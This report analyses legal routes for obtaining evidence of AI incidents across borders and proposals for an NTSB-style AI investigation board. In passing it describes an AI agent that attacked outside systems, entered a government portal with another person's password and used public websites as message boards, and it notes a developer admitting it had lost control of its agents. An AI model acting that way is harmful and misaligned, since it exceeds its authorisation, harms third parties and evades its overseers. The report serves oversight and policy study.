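One way for regulators to get evidence from the United States without relying on a crime is section 1782 of title 28 of the United States Code. It lets a federal court order a person or company in its district to produce evidence for a foreign tribunal. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that this could include evidence for a European Commission competition investigation, because the Commission would decide the case and courts could review its decision. The Privacy Commissioner also decides complaints,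 and could ask a US court to treat its investigations similarly.

The other route is the US SAFE WEB Act of 2006. It lets the FTC use its compulsory powers for a foreign agency that is investigating deceptive business practices or conduct similar to what the FTC polices. The FTC is already investigating OpenAI, so it might have the records before Australia asks. But this power is set to expire in September 2027, and the FTC can decline to help.

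An investigator whose job is only to find causes, not to punish anyone or decide a case, would have trouble using either route. Such investigators may therefore have the weakest claim to the transcript, even though they most need it to prevent another incident.

A parliamentary committee has even fewer options. It could summon an OpenAI employee in Sydney, but that person might have no access to test records in California. Parliament got more from its own government. In November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman, a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. They show how the government handled the incident and when each office learned of it, but they cannot replace the agent's transcript.

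Anyone combining the two countries' records also has to account for the time difference. The agent entered the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. An investigator who searched the portal's logs for 18 June would have missed it.

### When two countries' laws conflict

An American attorney general might subpoena a developer for every transcript in which an agent used somebody else's password. Some of those transcripts could be European customers' conversations, stored in Ireland. American law would generally require the developer to produce whatever it controls, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts sending personal data abroad. Under Article 48, a company can send the data in response to a foreign order only if the order rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty,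 or the company has another ground in the GDPR, such as the need to defend a legal claim. A company that breaks this rule risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

In a civil case the attorney general cannot use the treaty, so the company may have no way to obey both countries' laws. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that judges can order a company to produce evidence even if a foreign law forbids it. They should weigh how important the documents are, how specific the request is, where the information came from, whether there is another way to get it, and each country's interests.

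An investigator can avoid much of the conflict by asking first for transcripts of internal tests, which should contain little customer data. The developer can remove names and other identifying details from other records, as OpenAI had to do in the copyright case. Investigators of an agent's behaviour seldom need to trace a particular user, so removing these details should seldom hinder them.

A European order can conflict with American law too. A provider that receives a production order for contents may object that the Stored Communications Act forbids it to comply. Under the e-Evidence Regulation it has ten days to explain the conflict, and cannot object merely because the data is in the United States. If the issuing authority wants to continue, a court in that authority's country decides, and the order is on hold until it does. The court considers how closely the case and the provider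 are connected with each country, how serious the crime is and what penalties the provider might face. If it upholds the order, the provider has to break one law or the other. A CLOUD Act agreement between the EU and the United States could remove this conflict. The two sides opened negotiations in 2019, and until an agreement takes effect, a provider's objection could lead to a long court case.

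Export controls could also obstruct an investigator who wants to test a model. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models, including access by its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone and did not restore them worldwide until 1 July. If the European Commission appoints experts to test an American model under Article 92 of the AI Act, a similar order could forbid the developer from giving them access. The US government might make an exception for a foreign regulator, but the developer could not make one itself.

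### Sharing incident data between governments

In the Medicare case, OpenAI sent its first notice to Australia at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, to an email address that Services Australia provides for security tips from the public. Staff first saw it at 2.12 p.m. the next day. The Prime Minister's office, Australia's AI Safety Institute and the national cybersecurity officials took nine days to hear about it. The Cross-Border Data Forum cites an average of 20 hours between the discovery of a software weakness and a working attack on it. OpenAI's delay of several weeks did more harm, but a named contact in each country would have cost almost nothing and saved a day or more.

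The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, proposed one form of such links in a May 2026 report. The report mainly argues, as quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (2026), that existing ways to share and respond to cross-border AI risks are inadequate. According to The Future Society's *Research and insights*, it recommends a network across countries through which governments, international bodies and leading AI companies would jointly detect, prepare for and respond to incidents. In October the organisation added that each government needs to be able to detect and handle incidents at home and to have dedicated channels for warning others.

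The Medicare emails support both parts of that advice, because OpenAI's warning reached the right agency but then sat unread. A warning network would help governments limit the damage in the first days. But even a network that works well may not give anybody the right to demand a transcript, so investigators would still need another way to get the evidence.

Common formats would make whatever governments share easier to use. *Physical AI* (2026), a paper about AI that acts in the physical world, suggests common categories of incident, event records that different systems can read, and reliable ways to identify the model. Countries could share a description of the event while each controlled access to personal and security-sensitive data. In the July attack, for example, a victim abroad would have needed to know quickly which model was involved, but not how OpenAI had trained it.

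Chatham House (2026) notes that private companies control most of the relevant data on AI failures, and recommends that developers expand trusted ways of sharing it with governments. It also suggests that the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could write protocols for cross-border incidents. Officials could do this without waiting for a treaty. A protocol could set out whom to contact and what to send, but it could not override a privacy law or compel a company to answer.

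Perez goes further and proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators enforceable access to the evidence they need to decide whether to stop a system. He surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found that none fully specifies what people must preserve when they stop a system.

Under a 1999 agreement, American and Australian competition authorities can use their compulsory powers to collect evidence for each other, including in civil cases. A similar agreement for serious AI incidents would give regulators access to evidence abroad, though American support for it is doubtful. Australia could act alone by copying the EU's rule on representatives. Its planned AI safety legislation could require foreign developers to appoint somebody in Australia who must produce incident records and whom a regulator could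 fine. A developer could respond by leaving the market, but a company of OpenAI's size seems unlikely to leave just to withhold a few transcripts.

Governments have agreed only to something much looser. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It urges countries to set up systems for sharing reports of serious safety incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), but does not bind them. By 6 November thirty countries and the EU had endorsed it, The Future Society reports. The first signatories did not include the United States or China, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Without the United States, members of a sharing system would have no agreed right to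 obtain information from the country where OpenAI and Anthropic keep most of the evidence.

The United States has preferred to deal with China separately. The two governments discussed a channel for AI concerns on 20 September, and after their leaders met that week the United States announced one for AI incidents, Axios reported. A broader statement, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), followed on 10 November. Its signatories accept a common responsibility for safe AI and acknowledge that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

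## Proposals for a permanent investigation body with its own powers

Everyone who has investigated the July attack has either relied on OpenAI's permission or used powers that lawmakers wrote for other purposes, such as policing deceptive advertising. A permanent body could have its own staff and powers ready before the next incident. Proposals usually model it on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates air crashes.

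### How the National Transportation Safety Board works

Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation in 1975 so that the board could freely criticise the department, which includes the agencies that write the safety rules. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three can belong to one political party. Its staff of about 400 investigates roughly 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, and about 500 more on roads, railways, waterways and pipelines.

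US federal law requires the National Transportation Safety Board to investigate every civil aviation accident, so nobody has to decide whether an air crash deserves an inquiry. The aircraft's operator must notify the board immediately of any accident, which means an event that causes death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. The operator therefore doesn't have to judge whose fault it was. It must also report some near misses, such as a fire in flight, and preserve the wreckage and records until the board takes over. The board has more choice in other kinds of transport, where it can investigate any accident that it considers catastrophic or that involves recurring problems.

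The board also sets its own scope. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in flight. Investigators traced the cause to Boeing's factory, where workers had opened the panel for a repair and closed it without its four bolts. They then examined Boeing's training and record-keeping and the regulator's inspections of the factory, without needing permission from a minister or a judge. They published the basic facts within about a month of the accident and their conclusions about the cause after 17 months.

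Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board can enter the site of an accident, test parts of the aircraft, and inspect any related records or facilities, whoever holds them. The board can subpoena documents and witnesses, and ask a federal court to enforce its subpoenas. Its investigation takes priority over those of other federal agencies, unless the Attorney General concludes, after consulting the board's chair, that an intentional crime may have caused the accident.

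Since the board's staff cannot know every aircraft in detail, they invite companies and unions connected to the accident to join the investigation as "parties". The manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union, for example, would each supply technical experts, who work in groups under the board's investigators. Parties can't send lawyers or people who represent insurers or claimants, and they can't publish what they learn without approval. They can suggest findings, but the board's staff write the analysis without them, and the board's members vote on the cause.

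Companies sometimes break these rules. In 2018 the board removed Tesla as a party to its investigation of a fatal crash involving Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, because Tesla had published information about the case. Tesla said it had already withdrawn. The board finished the investigation without Tesla in 2020. In June 2024 the board stopped sharing information with Boeing after the company discussed the panel investigation with journalists, and subpoenaed it to appear at a hearing. The board seldom has to use its compulsory powers, but they let it require answers from a company even when cooperation breaks down.

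Federal law bars anyone from using the board's reports as evidence in a suit for damages. In practice the ban covers the board's conclusions about the cause, and both sides can use its factual records. A passenger's lawyer could tell a jury that the bolts were missing but could not quote the board's opinion of why they were missing. The ban does not protect a company from prosecution.

The board can recommend changes but not order them, and companies and regulators can reject or ignore its recommendations. In 2020 it complained that Tesla had not replied to its 2017 recommendations.

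### What would and would not carry over to AI

The automatic trigger would be the most valuable feature to copy. If Hugging Face had been legally required to notify a safety board in July, the board could have asked every large developer within hours whether any of its agents had been attacking outside systems. OpenAI had the evidence on its servers but did not connect it to the breach until 20 July, and a direct question might have shortened the delay.

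Other features depend on facts about aircraft that are not true of AI systems.

| Air crashes | AI incidents | Possible adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| The wreckage usually lies in one place, and investigators can keep it | Records sit with several companies, and some disappear within days | A duty to preserve records that starts automatically and covers third-party holders as soon as the board contacts them |
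| Regulators require flight recorders, which the board reads in its own laboratory | Developers choose what to record, and weights are secret and sometimes dangerous | Minimum logging rules, and a right to run the model on the developer's premises with tests that the board chooses |
| Accidents are conspicuous, and the board can investigate them all | Minor incidents may number in the thousands, and many go unnoticed | Full inquiries for severe or recurring harm, and random samples of the rest |
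| Airlines, unions and regulators all know the aircraft well | Often only the developer knows the model well | Places in the investigation for victims, cloud companies and outside researchers |

The board has already had to investigate secret technology. When a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry in Florida in 2016, killing the car's driver, investigators needed Tesla's own software to read much of the data that the car had recorded. They therefore relied on the company they were investigating to interpret the evidence, much as Wijk and colleagues relied on OpenAI. In response, the board recommended a standard format for data from automated vehicles. An AI board would need such a standard from the beginning.

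The number of incidents is a harder problem. If an AI board had opened a case for every organisation that OpenAI notified, most cases would have duplicated one another, because agents had used the same few tricks on many websites. The NTSB's authority to investigate recurring problems is a better starting point than its duty to investigate every air accident, because a single inquiry could cover all the agents that had used public websites as message boards.

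Aviation also has rules for investigations that cross borders. Under the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, the country where a crash happens normally leads the inquiry, and the countries where the aircraft was designed and built can each send a representative. Under similar rules for AI incidents, Australia would have led the Medicare inquiry, and an American representative could have helped it get the agent's transcript. But this arrangement depends on a treaty that nearly every country has joined, and governments have agreed on nothing comparable for AI.

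### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has tried something similar for computer security. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021, after Russian hackers got into federal agencies through an update to SolarWinds' software. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022. Its members were senior officials and people from companies such as Google. It had no subpoena power, so it could examine only what organisations agreed to provide.

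Its best-known report, published in April 2024, dealt with a breach at Microsoft. Chinese hackers had obtained one of the company's signing keys, used it to forge proof that they were legitimate users, and read the email of senior American officials, including the Commerce Secretary. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft cooperated, and during the review it corrected a public statement about how the hackers had probably got the key.

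The report is good evidence that a board can be useful, and even harshly critical, without compulsory powers. But Microsoft sells a lot of software to the federal government, which gave it a strong reason to help. The board never learned how the hackers had stolen the key, because Microsoft did not know either. A subpoena would not have solved that problem, though a duty to keep better logs might have. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, using detailed logs that the department had paid extra for.

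The board lost expertise because of its members' ties to industry. Members had to stand aside when their employers had an interest, so the deputy chair, Heather Adkins of Google, took no part in the review of Microsoft, a competitor. The board also never examined the SolarWinds attack, although Biden had ordered it to start there. It began with Log4j, a flawed piece of software that many companies used, and nobody outside the administration could make it follow the order.

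In January 2025 the new Trump administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including this board. The board's review of Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies stopped.

Congress could protect an AI board better by creating it in law. The Cyber Safety Review Board had only an executive order behind it. President Trump also removed the NTSB's vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, but the NTSB carried on because Congress had given it a legal duty to investigate, a budget and several other members.

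### The American proposals

Most proposals before Congress in 2026 deal with testing models before release or reporting incidents afterwards, and few deal with investigating the causes of incidents.

| Proposal | What would set it off | What developers would have to do | Who would examine them, or set the limits | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Building a model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train | Submit it for testing, and supply code, training data and weights on request | Department of Energy | Sent to a Senate committee in September 2025 |
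| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | The date of the annual audit, or a critical safety incident | Pay for audits and report incidents | Licensed outside organisations, under a new under secretary of commerce | Introduced in the House in July 2026 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (Moran) | Discovery of dangerous activity | Report it within seven days | Commerce Department, which would choose the models covered | Introduced in the House |
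| Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer, Lawler) | No particular event | Nothing specific, since the bill mainly calls for guidelines | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Announced on 9 September |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (Warner, Schatz) | The planned release of a model | Test it for safety and security first | The developer would run the tests | Blocked in the Senate on 29 September |
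| Cantwell's framework | The planned release of a model, or a serious incident | Give testers and auditors the access they need, and report incidents | Government and independent experts, using NIST's standards | Outline published on 7 October |
| Anthropic's draft | Regular evaluations, or the risk of a catastrophe | Accept an outside evaluator | An evaluator registered with the Commerce Department | Anthropic is lobbying for it |

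The Risk Evaluation Act would give officials the deepest access. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the Department of Energy would run standardised tests, some of them classified, to estimate how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident", which includes loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior". According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a developer that refused to comply would be fined at least $1 million a day, about twice what OpenAI spends each day on searching its records.

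But the department's job would be to predict incidents, and the bill bans untested models only when a developer deploys them, which means giving access to someone outside its custody. OpenAI never deployed the prototype behind the July attack, and the bill makes little provision for such a case. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing Senate leaders for a vote on AI legislation in September.

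The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) relies on private auditors. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) says the largest developers would undergo an independent audit every year, with the findings sent to the under secretary, the US Attorney General and any state attorneys general who sign up. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. A LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, notes that three of the bill's four definitions of an incident require no harm, so the bill might catch near misses that California's law leaves out. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could suspend a company's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

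Warner and Schatz's bill would establish an AI Safety Board. The requirement Warner stressed to reporters was testing before release (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*), although the board's name suggests a body like the NTSB. Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can prevent, and Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The bill's defeat therefore gives little indication of how many senators support it. Cruz also chairs the committee that has held the Risk Evaluation Act since 2025.

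In July Warner had published a different bill (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). It would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board and cover any model that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health. This definition could include a small but dangerous model that the Risk Evaluation Act's computing threshold would miss. To apply it, however, someone would have to judge each model's abilities, whereas a developer knows how much computing it used.

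Two House bills would give officials information but would not create an investigator. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* reports that under Moran's bill the Commerce Department would notify congressional leaders of the most serious incidents within 48 hours. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill cites the Hugging Face attack, but according to WLRN it provides guidelines on how to track agents, check who built them and monitor what they do. These guidelines could leave better records for an investigator to examine.

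Cantwell's framework comes closest to addressing investigations. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give qualified testers and auditors the access they need to "investigate serious incidents". Developers would also have to report any loss of control over autonomous agents, which would have covered what happened in July without any argument over deaths or damage. The framework leaves open who would appoint the investigators, and an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays would be in a weaker position than an NTSB investigator. The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI* welcomes the reliance on NIST because its standards are usually voluntary and flexible. Voluntary standards are a reason for others to worry, since access that a developer can decline is no better than what METR had in July.

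Anthropic's draft has a much higher threshold. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, which relies on reporting by Politico, the government could block a model only if it risked causing $1 billion in damage or killing or injuring more than 50 people. An evaluator, whom the developer could pay, would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department, which would then have to persuade a federal judge. The sum Hugging Face sought from OpenAI is a tenth of the damage threshold. The attack might still have qualified as a warning of something worse, but an evaluator would have had to argue this. The high threshold is easier to defend for an order that stops a product than for an inquiry, which burdens the developer far less.

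None of the published summaries of these proposals describes a power to demand records from cloud companies, victims or testing contractors. Without that power, officials would not have had direct access to Modal's logs in July. An AI board would need it, and Congress would also have to amend the Stored Communications Act.

Bills that Congress has not passed will lapse when its current term ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is therefore likely to become its chair. But Democrats would need some Republican support to get the 60 Senate votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster, and much more to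 override a presidential veto, which takes two-thirds of both houses. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers had no clear consensus on the core ideas.

House Democrats could act without the president by setting up a select committee on AI with subpoena power. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, would not rule one out. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions. A select committee could start quickly, but it would last only as long as the House kept renewing it, and politicians would choose which incidents it examined.

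A federal law could also remove existing powers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. If it displaced the reporting duties in California and New York before a federal body was ready, investigators would be worse off for a time. A coalition including Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund urged senators not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

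### Whether compulsion makes companies less candid

Opponents of compulsory powers argue that companies will respond by writing less down, bringing in lawyers sooner and keeping outsiders away. METR's investigators had a milder worry, wondering whether frank criticism would discourage developers from inviting outsiders at all. The objection deserves a proper test, because the power to seize documents is of little use if companies haven't written any.

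Aviation has had compulsory investigations for decades, and it also has one of the most successful voluntary reporting systems, which grew out of a crash. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but crews at other airlines had not heard about it.

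The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began receiving the reports instead. NASA cannot punish pilots, and it removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally does not penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

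Aviation's experience therefore counts against the broadest form of the objection, because compulsory accident investigations did not stop people from volunteering information about near misses. The reason seems to be that staff report to an organisation that has no power over them, and they get something in return. *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, describes the Secure AI Development Act, a bill that would create a voluntary reporting system for AI on the aviation model. To work as well as aviation's, the system would need to offer employees of AI companies comparable protection, particularly after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over confidential information.

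But most of NASA's reports come from individual pilots, and the objection is mainly about companies. Boeing's record is less encouraging. Two months after the panel blew out, it still had not given the NTSB the names of the 25 workers on the factory's door crew. It supplied them the same day that the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, complained at a Senate hearing. Boeing had also recorded over the security video that might have shown the work. Compelling Boeing to hand over the names was not enough to get the workers to talk. Homendy later became concerned that public interest in the names would frighten them into silence, and told her staff to protect their identities. Alabama's demand for a list of every OpenAI employee who had raised safety concerns risks frightening workers in the same way.

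The 2026 record gives little support to the idea that companies are candid when nobody compels them. OpenAI voluntarily announced its part in the Hugging Face attack and let METR in. But it was slow to disclose the German wiki posts and the Medicare access, and other developers were slow too. Objectors can fairly reply that these companies already expected lawsuits, so the threat of compulsion may have caused their silence. If so, removing that threat would mean giving up the ordinary lawsuits that any victim can bring, as well as any new powers.

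Subpoenas have not visibly reduced what OpenAI discloses. The company published its technical report two days after Alabama announced the first subpoena over the attack, and its framework for reporting misalignment and its agreements with outside researchers came later. Press coverage and the other inquiries probably explain much of this, and nobody can know what OpenAI would have published without a subpoena. The evidence covers only one company over four months, though a strong deterrent effect would have been easy to see even in that time.

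The thin response California says it got to its subpoena supports the objection better, because a company responds this way when it expects its documents to be used as evidence against it. Even so, OpenAI's admission of how often it had lost control of its agents came from that investigation, not from its voluntary reports.

The purpose of an inquiry may therefore matter more than whether it has compulsory powers. A safety board and a prosecutor can both issue subpoenas, but a company has more reason to explain itself to the board if the explanation cannot be used against it. The FRONTIER Act would weaken that distinction by sending audit reports straight to attorneys general. The NTSB's bar on using its conclusions as evidence covers only suits for damages, so copying it would not fully restore the distinction. Such a bar would keep the board's conclusions out of a suit for damages by Hugging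 Face, but perhaps not out of California's suit.

A 2022 US law on cyber attacks against critical infrastructure offers one possible model. Companies must report serious attacks within 72 hours, and regulators generally cannot use those reports to punish them. If a company does not report, the federal cybersecurity agency can subpoena the information and pass it to prosecutors or regulators. This gives companies a reason to report before anyone asks, but there is little experience of how it works in practice because the law depends on detailed regulations.

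An AI board could offer similar terms. Transcripts would have some protection from use in penalty cases if the developer handed them over promptly and in full, but none if the board had to subpoena them. The protection should not cover false or misleading reports. Otherwise, Cruise could have benefited from it after leaving the dragging out of its crash report. It also should not cover the original records when somebody else obtains them lawfully. Hugging Face could still demand the same transcripts in its own lawsuit, even if it could not quote the board's opinion of them.
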